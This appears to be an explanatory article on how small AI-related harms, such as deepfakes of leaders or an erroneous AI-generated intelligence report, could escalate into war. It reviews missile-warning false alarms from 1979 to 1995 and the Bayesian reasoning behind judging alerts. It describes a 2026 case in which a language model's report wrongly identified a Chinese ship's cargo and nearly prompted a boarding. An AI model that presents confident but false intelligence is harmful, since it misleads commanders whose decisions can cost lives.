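# How contained AI harms could set off nuclear or military escalation

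## How a contained harm can start a war

Military escalation is the growth of a conflict in intensity or scope. It can start with a mistake, and AI has become a new source of mistakes and fakes, such as an error in an intelligence report or a forged video of a leader. Most of these do little damage by themselves, but a government that already fears an attack may respond to one with force.

Suppose someone posts a forged forty-second clip of the president of a nuclear-armed country ordering his missile forces to fire on a neighbour. It appears in a quiet month, when nobody is fighting. The neighbour's radars detect no launch, and the president's office has all afternoon to deny the order. Share prices dip and some families near the border pack their cars. By the next evening, news outlets are reporting the clip as a deepfake, the usual word for audio, video or images made or altered with AI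 to show something that did not happen.

Now suppose the same person posts the same file on the third night of a missile exchange between the two countries. The neighbour's commanders already expect the next salvo to be worse than the last. Missiles are in the air, so radar no longer contradicts the clip. The president's office would deny the order whether or not it was real, so a denial is weak evidence. If the order is real, the commanders have only minutes to respond, so they may well fire.

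Both parts of this example are realistic. *Deepfakes and International Conflict* (Byman, Gao and colleagues, 2023) noted that nearly any actor in a conflict could already generate realistic audio, video and text of its opponent's leaders. The missile exchange has a precedent in the four-day conflict between India and Pakistan in May 2025, which the Institute for Security and Technology's *Crossed Wires and Rising Escalations* (2026) lists as a recent reminder of how quickly nuclear crises can appear. A "crisis" here is a period in which at least one state thinks an attack by another is a real possibility.

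The panic in the quiet month is a bounded harm, meaning that the incident itself limits its size. Only so many people see the clip, and they stop being frightened once they learn that it is fake. On the third night, the hoax might lead to unbounded escalation, in which a conflict grows to a size that the triggering incident does not limit. "Unbounded" here means that nobody could work out the size of the war from the size of the hoax. The war would still be finite, because arsenals are finite and people can stop at any step.

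### Five links from a false signal to a war

Between the clip and the war, five things have to happen.

1. A false signal arises. Someone forges a video, a sensor misreads sunlight, or a chatbot gets a ship's cargo wrong. This false or misread signal is the trigger.
2. It reaches people who can order force, or people who brief them.
3. They believe it in time to matter. The decision window is the time between a warning and the last moment at which leaders can still order a response. A hoax that collapses inside the window does no further harm.
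4. They order force.
5. The other side answers.

In 2016, a false news story prompted a veiled nuclear threat. The site AWD News reported that Israel had threatened Pakistan with nuclear attack if it interfered in Syria. Pakistan's defence minister believed the story and reminded Israel on Twitter that Pakistan had nuclear weapons too. James Johnson, who recounts the episode for the Modern War Institute at West Point, writes that the Israeli defence ministry then debunked the report. The exchange did not lead to the use of force.

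A case from the spring of 2026 went further. *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War* (Biddle, 2026) describes how an analyst at US Special Operations Command used a language model to produce an intelligence report, which wrongly identified a Chinese ship in the Middle East as carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme. The United States was at war with Iran at the time. American forces prepared to intercept and board the ship, and officials found the error shortly before the planned operation (Geo News, *AI-generated false intelligence nearly triggered US operation against Chinese ship*, 2026). The false signal arose, reached commanders and convinced them, but the chain broke at the fourth link. The account comes from CNN, which relied on four anonymous sources. One of them said that the report "almost started a war" (The Straits Times, *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board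 China ship*, 2026), which is one person's judgement about an untested fifth link. A boarding is a use of force, but China might have responded only with a diplomatic protest.

Nobody in that case set out to deceive anyone, although much of the official worry is about deception. A month before the story broke, Tucker (2026), in *AI-enabled deception threatens future operations, raises chances of large conflict*, reported a US special operations leader's warning about such deception. Slovic and Lin (2026), in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, describe a broader danger, arguing that current systems can amplify the blind spots of human decision-makers, speed up escalation and overwhelm leaders with information during a crisis. The trigger may not need to be false, since *AI in the information ecosystem and its impact on nuclear escalation* includes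 true but misleading content and distraction among the things that could raise nuclear risk.

### What happens after the first shot

At the fifth link, the size of the trigger stops mattering. RAND's 2008 monograph *Dangerous Thresholds*, by Morgan, Mueller and colleagues, defines escalation as an increase in the intensity or scope of a conflict that crosses a threshold at least one participant considers significant. Analysts often picture this as a ladder with a new threshold at each rung, for example from warning shots to strikes on bases, and then to strikes on cities. The Hague Centre for Strategic Studies (HCSS) adds sideways steps into new places or domains. It also points out that escalation easily reinforces itself, whatever the trigger was, because once a crisis has started, not losing becomes a goal of its own. By then each side is responding to the other's last move. Proof that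 the original video was fake would come too late to settle anything, because both sides would already have suffered casualties.

Terms for unwanted wars overlap, and authors use them differently. Barrett, Baum and Hostetler (2013), in *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War*, call a launch accidental when safeguards fail and a weapon goes off without direction from leaders. In an inadvertent war, leaders order what they regard as a counterattack because they wrongly think they are under attack. Most of the chains that start with a fake or a false alarm would end in this kind of war. If a third party planted the fake to set two states against each other, the war is also catalytic.

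Inadvertent *escalation* is different. As RAND uses the term, it results from a deliberate act by one side that did not expect its enemy to see the act as escalatory. Barrett's *False Alarms, True Dangers* gives the example of a conventional attack that damages the early-warning network of a state whose nuclear posture depends on warning. The attacker thinks it has hit a radar, while the defender thinks it is about to lose its deterrent. This can happen without a false signal, although one could easily have prompted the attack.

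### The arithmetic of a small trigger

The two nights of the opening example differ in one term of a short formula:

expected loss = direct loss + P(war | trigger, state of the world) × loss from war

The middle term is the probability of war given this trigger and the conditions when it occurred. To illustrate its effect with invented numbers, suppose that the hoax kills nobody by itself and that the war would kill 100 million people. If the probability of war given the hoax is 1 in 10 million in calm times, the expected loss is 10 deaths. If the probability is 1 in 1,000 during a crisis, the expected loss from the same hoax is 100,000 deaths.

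A ten-thousandfold jump can seem suspicious, so it helps to split the probability along the chain. Once the trigger exists, four links remain, and the overall probability from there is the product of their probabilities. The numbers for these links are also invented.

| Link | In calm | In a crisis |
|---|---|---|
| The signal reaches decision-makers | 1 in 20 | 1 in 2 |
| They believe it in time | 1 in 100 | 1 in 10 |
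| They order force | 1 in 100 | 1 in 10 |
| The other side answers, and war follows | 1 in 50 | 1 in 5 |
| All four | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 1,000 |

No single row changes by more than a factor of ten. Even in the crisis column, leaders who see the clip disbelieve it nine times out of ten, and those who believe it usually do not fire.

The formula needs two qualifications. First, it treats all wars as the same size, but a conflict might stop after a few strikes or use up both arsenals. Second, during a missile exchange, war may come even without the trigger. *A Model For The Probability Of Nuclear War*, by Baum, de Neufville and Barrett, describes 14 scenarios for how a nuclear war could begin, and in some of them a state intends to strike first. The formula should therefore count only the probability of war that the trigger adds to the risk already present in the crisis.

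A crisis may not push every row in the same direction. Commanders who expect tricks may check more carefully, and after repeated fakes they may ignore the next one. Analysts generally assume that the net effect is more danger. Barrett gives the usual reason: leaders in a crisis may be more disposed, psychologically or strategically, to launch on what look like credible signs of attack. That claim about how people behave under stress is plausible, but the case is stronger for missile warning, where some of the change is procedural.

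### How a crisis lowers the bar for a warning

An early-warning system is the set of satellites, radars and command posts that detect and report missile launches. It is part of nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), the people, sensors, communications and procedures a state uses to warn, order and restrain its nuclear forces. Satellites detect the hot exhaust of a launch, and radars detect the missile in flight. Either can be wrong, so operators check whether both show the same event.

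Barrett and colleagues describe the American procedure as a series of conferences. A sign of attack on one sensor system leads to a Missile Display Conference, where operators investigate. If a second system corroborates the sign, they call a Threat Assessment Conference. If they then have high confidence that the attack is real, a Missile Attack Conference brings in the president, who must decide whether to fire. From 1977 to 1983, between 43 and 255 false indications a year reached the first conference. Two a year reached the second in three of those years, and none did in the other four. In calm times, then, operators dismiss nearly all false signals early. A single person can also dismiss one, as a Soviet duty officer did with a satellite alarm in 1983.

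The procedure is dangerous because it leaves so little time to decide. The United States and Russia have both worried that a first strike would wreck their ability to give orders, so both built the capability to launch under attack, which means firing after detecting an attack but before the incoming warheads land. Leaders have at most about half an hour to decide if a missile comes from another continent, and may have effectively no time if it comes from a submarine close to the coast.

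Barrett and colleagues assume that both countries wait for satellite and radar evidence in normal times but accept either one alone in a crisis. They call the two-sensor version "launch under attack" and the one-sensor version "launch on warning". The *Appendix and Supplement* to their study cites another crisis rule, under which operators count the loss of a sensor to presumed hostile action as a positive sign of attack. A radar failure that would be treated as a maintenance problem in a quiet month could therefore, in a crisis, be all the evidence that a high-confidence warning requires. These descriptions rest on unclassified sources, many from the 1980s and 1990s, and governments may deliberately keep their real postures vague.

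Barrett and colleagues put such assumptions into a probability model and estimated a mean risk of about 2 per cent a year that the US or Russia would launch in response to a false alarm, with a very wide 90 per cent range of 0.02 to 7 per cent. About half of the risk comes from crises, even though the model's inputs (roughly one crisis every few decades, lasting two to four weeks) put the two countries in crisis only about 0.16 per cent of the time, or some fourteen hours a year on average. An hour of crisis is therefore several hundred times as dangerous as an hour of calm. Part of that difference is built in, because the modellers had already set a lower evidence threshold for crises. The estimate for calm periods is shakier, because it depends on leaders being willing to believe an attack out of the blue. If they never would, all of the modelled risk would come from crises.

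Not everyone can tell when there is a crisis. In 1983, Soviet leaders for a time believed that a NATO exercise, Able Archer, was cover for a nuclear strike. Barrett calls this a one-sided crisis, because only Moscow thought there was one. Someone who released a hoax during the exercise would have been wrong to assume that tensions were low.

### Why harmless incidents teach so little

Engineers and regulators normally learn from small failures. A fault hurts or nearly hurts someone, and the next design is better. This method has two problems when applied to false signals that could start a war.

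One is rarity. Suppose an event has had *n* chances to happen and never has. A standard way to estimate its probability is to start by treating every value between 0 and 1 as equally likely, then update on the record. The average estimate is then 1/(*n* + 2). Barrett and colleagues use this method to estimate the chance that leaders would launch on a false alarm. After a thousand harmless hoaxes, the estimate is about 1 in 1,000, and it would take about ten million to reach the 1 in 10 million of the calm example. The method also has an odd side effect, which Barrett and colleagues point out. With fewer false alarms on record, the estimated chance that any one of them leads to a launch is higher, because there is less evidence that alarms are harmless.

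A worse problem is that the thousand hoaxes happened in calm periods, while the *n* for a crisis should count only hoaxes that happened during one. If there have been two, the formula gives an estimate of 1 in 4, which is not credible because it rests on almost no data. A somewhat longer record would not help much. If the true probability of war from a hoax during a crisis is 1 in 1,000, twenty such hoaxes will pass without a war about 98 times in 100. Officials would then relax, even though each hoax had carried an expected loss of 100,000 lives.

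Messmer (2025), in *What happens if AI goes nuclear*, describes the same gap as a problem of training data. Little data from nuclear crises exists, and it differs from peacetime data, so a system trained on other data is more likely to miss or misread the signals in a crisis. She also thinks that AI in early warning could lower the risk if it gave leaders more time to decide. The shortage of crisis data makes this hard to check as well.

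Incidents in calm periods show how false signals arise and which checks catch them, so they help explain the first two links. They provide little evidence about belief under pressure, the order to fire or the enemy's reply. The false report on the Chinese ship is more informative than most because it came in the middle of a war and convinced the people it reached. But it provides no evidence about what Beijing would have done if American forces had boarded the ship.

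## False alarms in missile warning since 1979

Missile warning crews have more experience with false signals than anyone else in a nuclear command. Four of their false alarms escalated far enough to be documented in inquiries, declassified memos or participants' accounts. Two were American (November 1979 and June 1980), one was Soviet (September 1983) and one was Russian (January 1995). These cases show how trained people responded when a screen indicated an attack that was not happening, though none involved AI or a hoax.

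Most false signals never get past a Missile Display Conference. *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (1980), a report by Senators Hart and Goldwater, found that only four alarms in 1979 and 1980 reached the next level, the Threat Assessment Conference, which brings in people as senior as the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Real objects caused two of the four. One was a falling rocket body that a radar in Oregon registered as a submarine-launched missile. The other was a Soviet training launch of four missiles near the Kuril Islands, one of which seemed for a time to be heading for the United States. Computers at NORAD, the joint US–Canadian air defence command, produced the remaining two alarms.

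Four command posts shared the work of missile warning: NORAD's, inside Cheyenne Mountain in Colorado; the headquarters of the Strategic Air Command (SAC), which controlled the bombers and land-based missiles; the National Military Command Center in the Pentagon; and a reserve centre in Maryland. Satellites and the newest radars for spotting submarine-launched missiles sent their data to all four. Other radars reported only to NORAD, which sent its analysis to the other three posts. A duty officer at SAC or the Pentagon therefore had two displays to compare, one with data straight from the sensors and one with NORAD's analysis.

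### November 1979: an exercise on the live screens

On 9 November 1979 a simulated Soviet attack appeared on NORAD's live display, and the computers automatically passed it on to command centres in the United States, Canada and Britain. According to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), a collection of declassified documents with commentary, the data came from software for testing NORAD's computers, and nobody could explain how it had got onto the live display. Newspapers had reported that someone loaded the wrong training tape. NORAD's commander later conceded that engineers could not reproduce the failure.

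The mistake was possible because NORAD was testing software on the same system it used for warning. It had asked for a separate test computer, but the request failed for lack of money. After the false alarm, NORAD got a separate test centre for $16 million, according to the GAO's *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), an audit for Congress.

*A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* (Wright, 2015) describes screens showing what looked like unmistakable signs of an all-out strike on command centres, bombers and land-based missiles. An officer at the Pentagon called a Threat Assessment Conference. Ten fighters took off, and so did the airborne command post from which a president would direct a nuclear war, although the president was not on board.

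Within a minute, however, officers at SAC and the Pentagon had noticed that the sensor data did not match NORAD's display. The display showed more than 200 incoming submarine-launched missiles, but the satellites had picked up no launches, and the radars that should have been tracking the missiles were working normally and had detected none. Less than six minutes after the first alarm, the officers had firmly concluded that the attack was not real. This account comes from Defence Secretary Harold Brown's memo to President Carter, which is part of *NORAD False Alarm*, by Odom, Brzezinski and Brown (1979).

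Brown also told Carter that no nuclear forces had gone on higher alert, but Kimball (2019) writes that American bombers and missiles went on full alert. Brown's version is better evidence because he wrote it within two weeks of the false alarm for a president who could have checked it, although he had a stake in defending the system.

The best-known story about these alarms is hard to date. Robert Gates, later director of the CIA, writes in his memoirs that a military aide, William Odom, woke Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, at three in the morning. Odom reported 250 Soviet missiles, then called back to say there were 2,200. Brzezinski was a minute away from phoning the president when Odom called a third time to say that other warning systems showed nothing. Gates heard this from Brzezinski and blames an exercise tape, which points to November 1979, the date the National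 Security Archive gives. Kimball puts the call on 3 June 1980, which fits the hour better. The National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022) documents another call, at four in the morning on 3 October 1979, but this one went to Odom and concerned the supposed missile off Oregon. Brzezinski may have run several nights together. If the story is broadly right, a false warning came closer to reaching the president than either Brown's memo or the Senate inquiry suggests.

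Five days after the November alarm, Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev wrote to Carter that it had been "fraught with a tremendous danger". The United States replied that his message was "inaccurate and unacceptable". Marshall Shulman, a State Department adviser, thought the reply was insulting and complained in a memo that officials had become complacent about false alerts.

### June 1980: twos in place of zeros

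In June 1980, a failing 46-cent chip at NORAD caused a false warning of a missile attack. NORAD sent a constant test message to the other command posts to check that its lines to them were working. The message had the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros where the numbers of missiles would go, and the chip began to replace some of the zeros with twos. Missiles appeared on the other command posts' screens, but NORAD's own screens stayed normal because it had no display of what it was sending.

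A first sign came on 28 May, when displays at SAC showed 2,020 missiles for six seconds and those at the reserve centre briefly showed 9,000. Nobody called a conference. On 3 June, false numbers kept reappearing over a much longer period. The times below are in US Eastern time and follow *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (2023), which reconstructs the night from official records that disagree on some details.

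| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 02:25 | SAC's display shows 2 submarine-launched missiles, then 200 |
| 02:27 | SAC orders bomber and tanker crews to board and start their engines |
| 02:28 | NORAD reports that no sensor has detected anything |
| 02:29 | SAC's display has cleared; crews shut down their engines but stay aboard |
| 02:31 | SAC's display shows 2,020 land-based missiles |
| 02:37 | The Pentagon's display shows 200 submarine-launched missiles |
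| 02:39 | The Pentagon duty officer calls a Missile Display Conference; soon afterwards a display shows 220 missiles that have already landed |
| 02:49 | The duty officer raises it to a Threat Assessment Conference |
| 02:51 | The Pacific Command's airborne command post takes off |
| 02:54 | NORAD formally reports that there is no attack |
| 02:58 | SAC ends its alert, a minute after the conference closes |

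Air Force personnel told the Senate inquiry that all the command posts decided within minutes that the data were wrong. The sensors showed nothing, different posts were getting different numbers, and the numbers did not fit any pattern an attack would produce. Yet the alarm went on for half an hour. Hart and Goldwater explain that the Pentagon duty officer called the higher conference to close the incident and make sure everyone knew there was no threat. The 2023 reconstruction calls this explanation "way too generous" and finds no reasonable one for the conference. It blames the checklists, which had no entry for a display that nobody trusted, so officers kept working through the steps for a possible attack. These included protective measures, one of which put an aircraft in the air.

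Three days later NORAD ran the system in the same configuration to find the fault, and the false missile displays reappeared. SAC sent its crews to their aircraft again, although everyone knew that the system was producing errors. The Pentagon's conference ended four minutes after the first false display, but SAC took another 13 minutes to stand down.

Investigators concluded that the chip was at fault. That explanation is incomplete, because stray twos could not have produced a count of 9,000 missiles, or the count of 6 that appeared at the Pentagon on 6 June. Brown also told Carter that NORAD could not make the circuit fail again in tests, and Carter put an exclamation mark beside the sentence. The repairs did not depend on the diagnosis being right. NORAD removed the missile counts from the test message and added a display of everything it sent. SAC told its duty officers that, under most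 conditions, they should compare NORAD's data with data from the sensors before alerting the crews.

*Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* also discusses what would have happened if the display had shown an AI system's assessment of the situation instead of random numbers. A call to NORAD might then not have settled whether the alarm was real, because the people there might not have known how the system reached its assessment.

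### September 1983: sunlight on high clouds

The Soviet alarm came at a much worse time, which Moscow, at least, saw as a crisis. On 1 September 1983 the Soviet military had shot down a Korean Air Lines passenger jet that had strayed into Soviet airspace, killing all 269 people on board. The United States was about to deploy new Pershing II ballistic missiles and cruise missiles in Western Europe in response to Soviet SS-20 missiles. In a secret speech published by the National Security Archive (2018), Yuri Andropov, who headed the KGB before he became Soviet leader, described the agency's main objective from 1981 as not missing the enemy's preparations for a nuclear strike.

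Soviet radars could detect warheads only once they had risen above the horizon, which left leaders perhaps 15 minutes to decide. To extend this to about 30 minutes, the military had added Oko, a system of satellites that could detect the launches themselves. Of the first 13 satellites, launched between 1972 and 1979, only seven worked for more than 100 days, according to *History and the Current Status of the Russian Early-Warning System* (Podvig, 2002). Each satellite carried an explosive package that went off if it lost contact with the ground, and 11 of the first 31 were destroyed this way. Oko went on combat duty in 1982 despite these failures.

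Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was in command at Oko's control centre south of Moscow. He knew the system's weaknesses better than most officers would have. Russia Matters' *Nuclear Near Miss* (2018) describes him as a software engineer who spent most of his time refining Oko's programs and took regular 12-hour shifts at the centre to keep up with how the system worked.

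The alarm probably came from how the satellites viewed the United States. They travelled on long, narrow orbits and took turns watching the American missile fields from the highest part of each orbit. Their sensors could detect a burning rocket motor against black space but not against the Earth's surface, so the designers had them look past the edge of the planet at a grazing angle, where a rising missile would soon stand out against the sky. This angle also helped because the line of sight passed through a lot of air, which absorbed much of the sunlight coming off the ground and clouds.

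Forden, Podvig and Postol (2000), in *False alarm, nuclear danger*, worked out what Cosmos 1382, the satellite on watch that night, would have had in view. It was almost 32,000 kilometres above northern Europe, close to the top of its orbit. Europe was dark, but it was still daytime in Montana, where Malmstrom Air Force Base had the main American field of intercontinental missiles. When the alarm went off, a line from the satellite to Malmstrom, extended into space, would have hit the sun.

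Clouds usually scatter sunlight in all directions, so little of it reaches any one point. But when the sun, the missile field and the satellite lined up near the autumn equinox, high clouds could reflect a concentrated glint at the sensor, as mirrors would. The clouds would also have been above much of the air that was supposed to absorb this light. To the infrared sensor, the glint looked like the hot gas behind a missile. The computer reported one launch, then a second, and then more as sunlight reflected off other clouds, five in all.

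Forden and colleagues are guessing about the clouds, which they infer from the geometry. They find some support in what the Soviet Union did next. In 1984 it apparently began using a satellite in geostationary orbit over the eastern Atlantic as a backup, so that two satellites would view the missile fields from very different angles and the sun could not dazzle both at once. Podvig reports a later explanation that blamed software that could not handle reflections of the sun. Both accounts could be true, since a rare glint would have done no harm if the software had been able to discard it.

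Petrov later said he doubted the alarm because he expected an American first strike to be massive, thought nobody would start a war with five missiles, and distrusted the satellites. Physics Today reports that the ground radars, which were more reliable, showed nothing unusual.

Some of these reasons were better than others. If satellites gave about 30 minutes' warning and radars about 15, the radars would also have detected nothing for the first 15 minutes of a real attack. Any judgement Petrov made in those minutes had to rest on the number of missiles and on what he knew about Oko. The number was small partly by luck. An attack with five missiles looked absurd, but the American displays of 1979 and 1980 had shown hundreds or thousands, and reflections from more clouds might have produced a count that he could not dismiss so easily. His distrust of the system was the more dependable reason,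 but an officer who had not worked on its software might not have shared it.

Accounts differ on what Petrov did after concluding that the alarm was false. According to the BBC's *Stanislav Petrov*, he decided not to report the launches to his superiors. According to other accounts, he called them to say that the alarm was false. Forden and colleagues think the warnings may already have gone to the General Staff automatically, because Petrov remembered officers there phoning him for information. If so, he could not have kept the alarm from them, but he did tell them it was wrong. Nobody has published exactly when the episode ended, but a real missile from Montana would have landed in about half an hour, so the doubt cannot have lasted much longer than that.

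Petrov believed that the investigators who questioned him afterwards wanted to blame him rather than admit that the military had rushed a flawed system into service.

### January 1995: a research rocket off Norway

The Russian alarm of 25 January 1995 differed from the other three because a real rocket caused it. Norwegian and American scientists had launched the rocket from Andøya, an island off northern Norway, to study the northern lights. Norway had announced the launch weeks earlier, but the notice never reached the radar crews. The crews saw a large multistage rocket climbing from the direction of the Norwegian Sea, where American submarines might patrol. A single missile from there could begin a larger attack, since a nuclear explosion at high altitude might blind the radars.

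Russia could not use its early-warning satellites to check the alarm, because they could detect launches from American territory but not from the areas where submarines patrolled, as Podvig (2003) explains in *Russian Early-Warning System and Danger of Inadvertent Launch*. Radar operators therefore had to track the rocket for several minutes, until its path showed that it was not heading for Russia. The rocket came down in the sea near Spitsbergen.

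This was also the only one of the four alarms said to have reached a head of state. The next day, President Boris Yeltsin announced that he had used his nuclear briefcase for the first time. The briefcase lets a Russian president consult his commanders and authorise a launch. Yeltsin's announcement is weak evidence of how seriously anyone took the threat, because he made it early in an unpopular war in Chechnya, when he had reason to want to appear vigilant.

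The Cold War was over by then, and probably few people in Moscow expected an American attack that week. Chatham House therefore compared the case with the alarms of 1983 to see how much political tension affects the way people misread a warning. Because only one case comes from a calm period, the comparison can suggest an answer but cannot measure the effect.

### How close did these alarms come to war?

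Official judgements of the American alarms seem to conflict. Hart and Goldwater denied that the United States was in any way close to starting a nuclear war in June 1980. They argued that the system as a whole worked because people caught the machines' errors. Brown had concluded much the same about the 1979 alarm. But the GAO wrote in 1981 that the false warnings had "nearly caused an international crisis", and in 1985 a GAO witness told Congress that American forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions".

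The senators and the auditors disagreed largely because they were assessing different risks. The senators considered a nuclear launch, which would have required a Missile Attack Conference with the president, and no American officer had ever called one. The auditors worried about lesser reactions such as bomber alerts, which did happen. An adversary can see some of these reactions. In 1980 journalists asked Pentagon officials whether Soviet duty officers might detect an American alert, raise their own and start a chain reaction. One official would say only that he hoped the Soviet Union had safeguards as good as America's.

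There is real disagreement about the 1983 false alarm. Many accounts credit luck and Petrov's judgement. The BBC says he may have saved the world, and Forden and colleagues call the incident "all but disastrous". Petrov told the BBC that nobody would have objected if he had reported the alarm up the chain of command as genuine.

The opposing case starts with the fact that Petrov could not launch anything. At least three command centres stood above his: those of the early-warning army, the Air Defence Forces and the General Staff. Only the General Staff, with the political leadership, could have ordered a response. Podvig also argues that the Soviet Union never made it the main plan to fire before enemy warheads landed, and that its warning network had too many gaps to support such a plan. Soviet planners expected hours or days of rising tension before any nuclear war, giving them time to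 ready their forces, and they trusted that enough weapons would survive a first strike for retaliation. On this view, a false alarm could at most have produced a preliminary command. That command would have prepared the forces to retaliate, but no missile would have left its silo until nuclear weapons had exploded on Soviet soil.

If this is right, the popular version of the story is wrong, and Barrett and colleagues' probability model, which assumes that Moscow might fire on sensor evidence alone, overstates the Soviet share of the risk. But the argument is based on the plans, and frightened leaders can depart from plans. It is least reassuring for the autumn of 1983, when even a preliminary command would have been dangerous and some of those leaders thought that the period of tension had already begun.

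The evidence is also better for the American alarms, which are documented in logs and memos from the time. Accounts of the Soviet alarm rely on the memories of Petrov and a few other officers, and on what analysts can infer from the hardware. Very little is public about what the General Staff saw or said that night. The record does not support the claim that Petrov alone prevented a war, since several people would have had to make further mistakes before anyone fired. It also cannot show that the officers above him would have caught the error, because he had already told them, or was about to tell them, that the alarm was false.

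Luck played a clearer part in the timing. In each American case, officers dismissed the alarm because their sensors detected no missiles. The political scientist Scott Sagan, as summarised by the National Security Archive, argues that if the alarms had coincided with Soviet missile tests or a serious political confrontation, officers could have launched bombers or worse. The Soviet training launch near the Kuril Islands, which had prompted a Threat Assessment Conference, took place on 15 March 1980, eleven weeks before the chip failed. If the chip had failed during that launch, the false twos would have appeared on SAC's display while satellites were detecting real submarine-launched missiles.

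### False alerts sent to the public

In January 2018, as in November 1979, material from an exercise led to a false warning. On 13 January, after months of North Korean missile tests, residents of Hawaii received a phone alert about an incoming ballistic missile that ended with the words "this is not a drill". An employee of the state's emergency agency had sent it during an exercise. He told federal investigators that he had believed the attack was real because the recording his supervisor played for the exercise included the same words.

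The US military told the state within minutes that it had detected no launch. But the agency had no correction ready to send, and 38 minutes passed before one reached the same phones. In the meantime people hid in bathrooms and storm drains and called their families to say goodbye.

On 26 June 2026 the United Arab Emirates made a similar mistake in a more dangerous situation. A missile alert went out in Dubai, the first since the United States and Iran had reached an interim ceasefire a week earlier, according to the Associated Press' *Missile alert goes off in Dubai but authorities quickly tell the public* (2026). The day before, a drone had hit a tanker off Oman, and Iran was suspected. This time the authorities quickly told people to disregard the warning. The national emergency agency later apologised and blamed a technical fault in its early-warning system, according to Lacsina's *False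 emergency alerts in UAE traced to technical malfunction*.

In 1979 and 1980, false warnings reached people who commanded weapons, and the public learned of them only later. The alerts in Hawaii and Dubai went to the public, while military commanders had better information. The harm from such public alerts therefore usually stays contained, even when they frighten a million people. Someone who receives one on a phone has no second display to check it against and can do little except take cover. An Emirati commander who saw the alert in June might well have feared that the ceasefire was over, but he could have checked his own radar before acting.

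## How an alert is judged in a few minutes

A commander who doubts an alert can check it against a second source, but the check takes time. For a missile alert, the commander may have less than twenty minutes, and sometimes has no time to check at all. A short rule of probability shows how much the check helps, and why the same alert should worry a commander far more in a crisis than in a quiet month.

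### The minutes available

A missile fired between Russia and the United States lands after about thirty minutes, but leaders have less time than that to decide how to respond. Barrett and colleagues measure the decision window from when the sensors have produced enough evidence to put before a leader to the "use-it-or-lose-it point", after which the incoming attack could prevent a coordinated reply. They base the window's length on a 1986 study by Michael Wallace and colleagues, which gave a best guess, an optimistic figure and a pessimistic figure for each case.

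| Country warned and type of missile | Window if one type of sensor is enough | Window if satellite and radar must agree |
|---|---|---|
| US, intercontinental | 20 minutes (15 to 25.5) | 15 minutes (8 to 22.5) |
| Russia, intercontinental | 16 minutes (9 to 23) | 11 minutes (2 to 20) |
| US, submarine-launched | 3 minutes (0 to 5.5) | none (0 to 2.5) |
| Russia, submarine-launched | none (0 to 1) | none (0 to 1) |

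An intercontinental attack on the United States would run roughly as follows. The lengths of the two windows are the best guesses above, and their timing within the thirty minutes is approximate.

| Minute | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 | Missiles leave their silos |
| 1 | Satellites detect the hot exhaust |
| 3 | Crews have checked the satellite data; the window opens if one sensor is enough |
| 8 | Radar confirms the attack; the window opens if both sensors must agree |
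| 8 to 23 | The president hears a briefing and chooses whether and how to respond |
| 23 | Last moment for an order |
| 23 to 30 | Commanders pass on the order; crews authenticate it and fire |
| 30 | The first warheads land |

Waiting for the radar takes five of the president's twenty minutes. If the missile comes from a submarine near the coast, the same wait leaves the president no time to decide. In that case, Russian leaders have no usable time to decide even if they trust a single sensor.

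Newer weapons may shorten the time further. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) puts the traditional window at roughly 15 to 30 minutes and says that hypersonic gliders cut it to under 10. The gliders can manoeuvre around sensors and so come much closer before anyone detects them, though they are not much faster than intercontinental missiles. A satellite could still see the rocket that lifts the glider, so the time lost would mostly be time for the radar check.

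The same article describes how leaders under time pressure tend to "lock in" on the first ideas they hear. In the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, many of the most dangerous American options came up in the first frantic days, and Kennedy's advisers had time to discard them. A president with fifteen minutes to decide would not have time to do the same.

A leader can let the window for launching close, absorb the attack if it is real, and retaliate with whatever survives. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Reducing the Risk of Nuclear War* (2016) argues that the ability to launch this quickly significantly raises the risk of a mistaken attack and brings no appreciable benefit. But as long as both countries keep the option to launch quickly, someone has to judge how likely an alert is to be real.

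### From an alert to a probability

Sensors make two kinds of error, as *Bayesian Updating of the Probability of Nuclear Attack* sets out: they miss real attacks, and they raise false alerts. Bayes' rule takes both into account. Let A stand for an attack today and S for an alert from the sensor today. There are two ways to write the probability that both happen:

P(A and S) = P(S | A) × P(A) = P(A | S) × P(S)

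The upright bar means "given". Dividing by P(S) gives the probability of an attack given an alert:

P(A | S) = P(S | A) × P(A) / P(S)

Alerts come either with an attack or without one, so the bottom term has two parts:

P(S) = P(S | A) × P(A) + P(S | no A) × P(no A)

P(A) is the prior probability, meaning how likely an attack seemed before the alert arrived.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a sensor detects 99 per cent of attacks and gives a false alarm on one day in 1,000, and that in calm times the chance of an attack on any day is one in a million. Over a million such days there would be about one attack, which the sensor would almost certainly detect, and about 1,000 false alarms. The chance that an alert signalled a real attack would therefore be about 0.1 per cent.

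If the chance of an attack on any given day of a crisis is one in 1,000, a million such days would bring 1,000 attacks. The sensor would catch 990 of them and raise 999 false alarms. An alert would then mean about a 50 per cent chance of attack, although the sensor is as reliable as before.

The actual American false alarm rate was higher than one in 1,000 days. Six false signals reached a Threat Assessment Conference from 1977 to 1983, or a little over two per 1,000 days. At that rate, the formula would give about a 30 per cent chance of attack after an alert at this level on a crisis day.

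### What a second sensor adds

The effect of a second sensor is easier to see in odds, the chance that something is true divided by the chance that it is false. In this form Bayes' rule becomes a multiplication:

odds after the alert = odds before × P(S | A) / P(S | no A)

For the invented sensor, the last term is 0.99 / 0.001, so an alert multiplies the odds of attack by 990. Silence multiplies them by 0.01 / 0.999, or about one hundredth. Suppose the first sensor has already brought the chance of attack to 50 per cent in a crisis, and the commander checks a second sensor with the same error rates.

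| Second sensor | Odds multiplied by | Chance of attack |
|---|---|---|
| Independent and silent | about 1/100 | about 1% |
| Independent and also alarmed | 990 | about 99.9% |
| Alarmed, but one cause would fool both | about 1 | about 50% |

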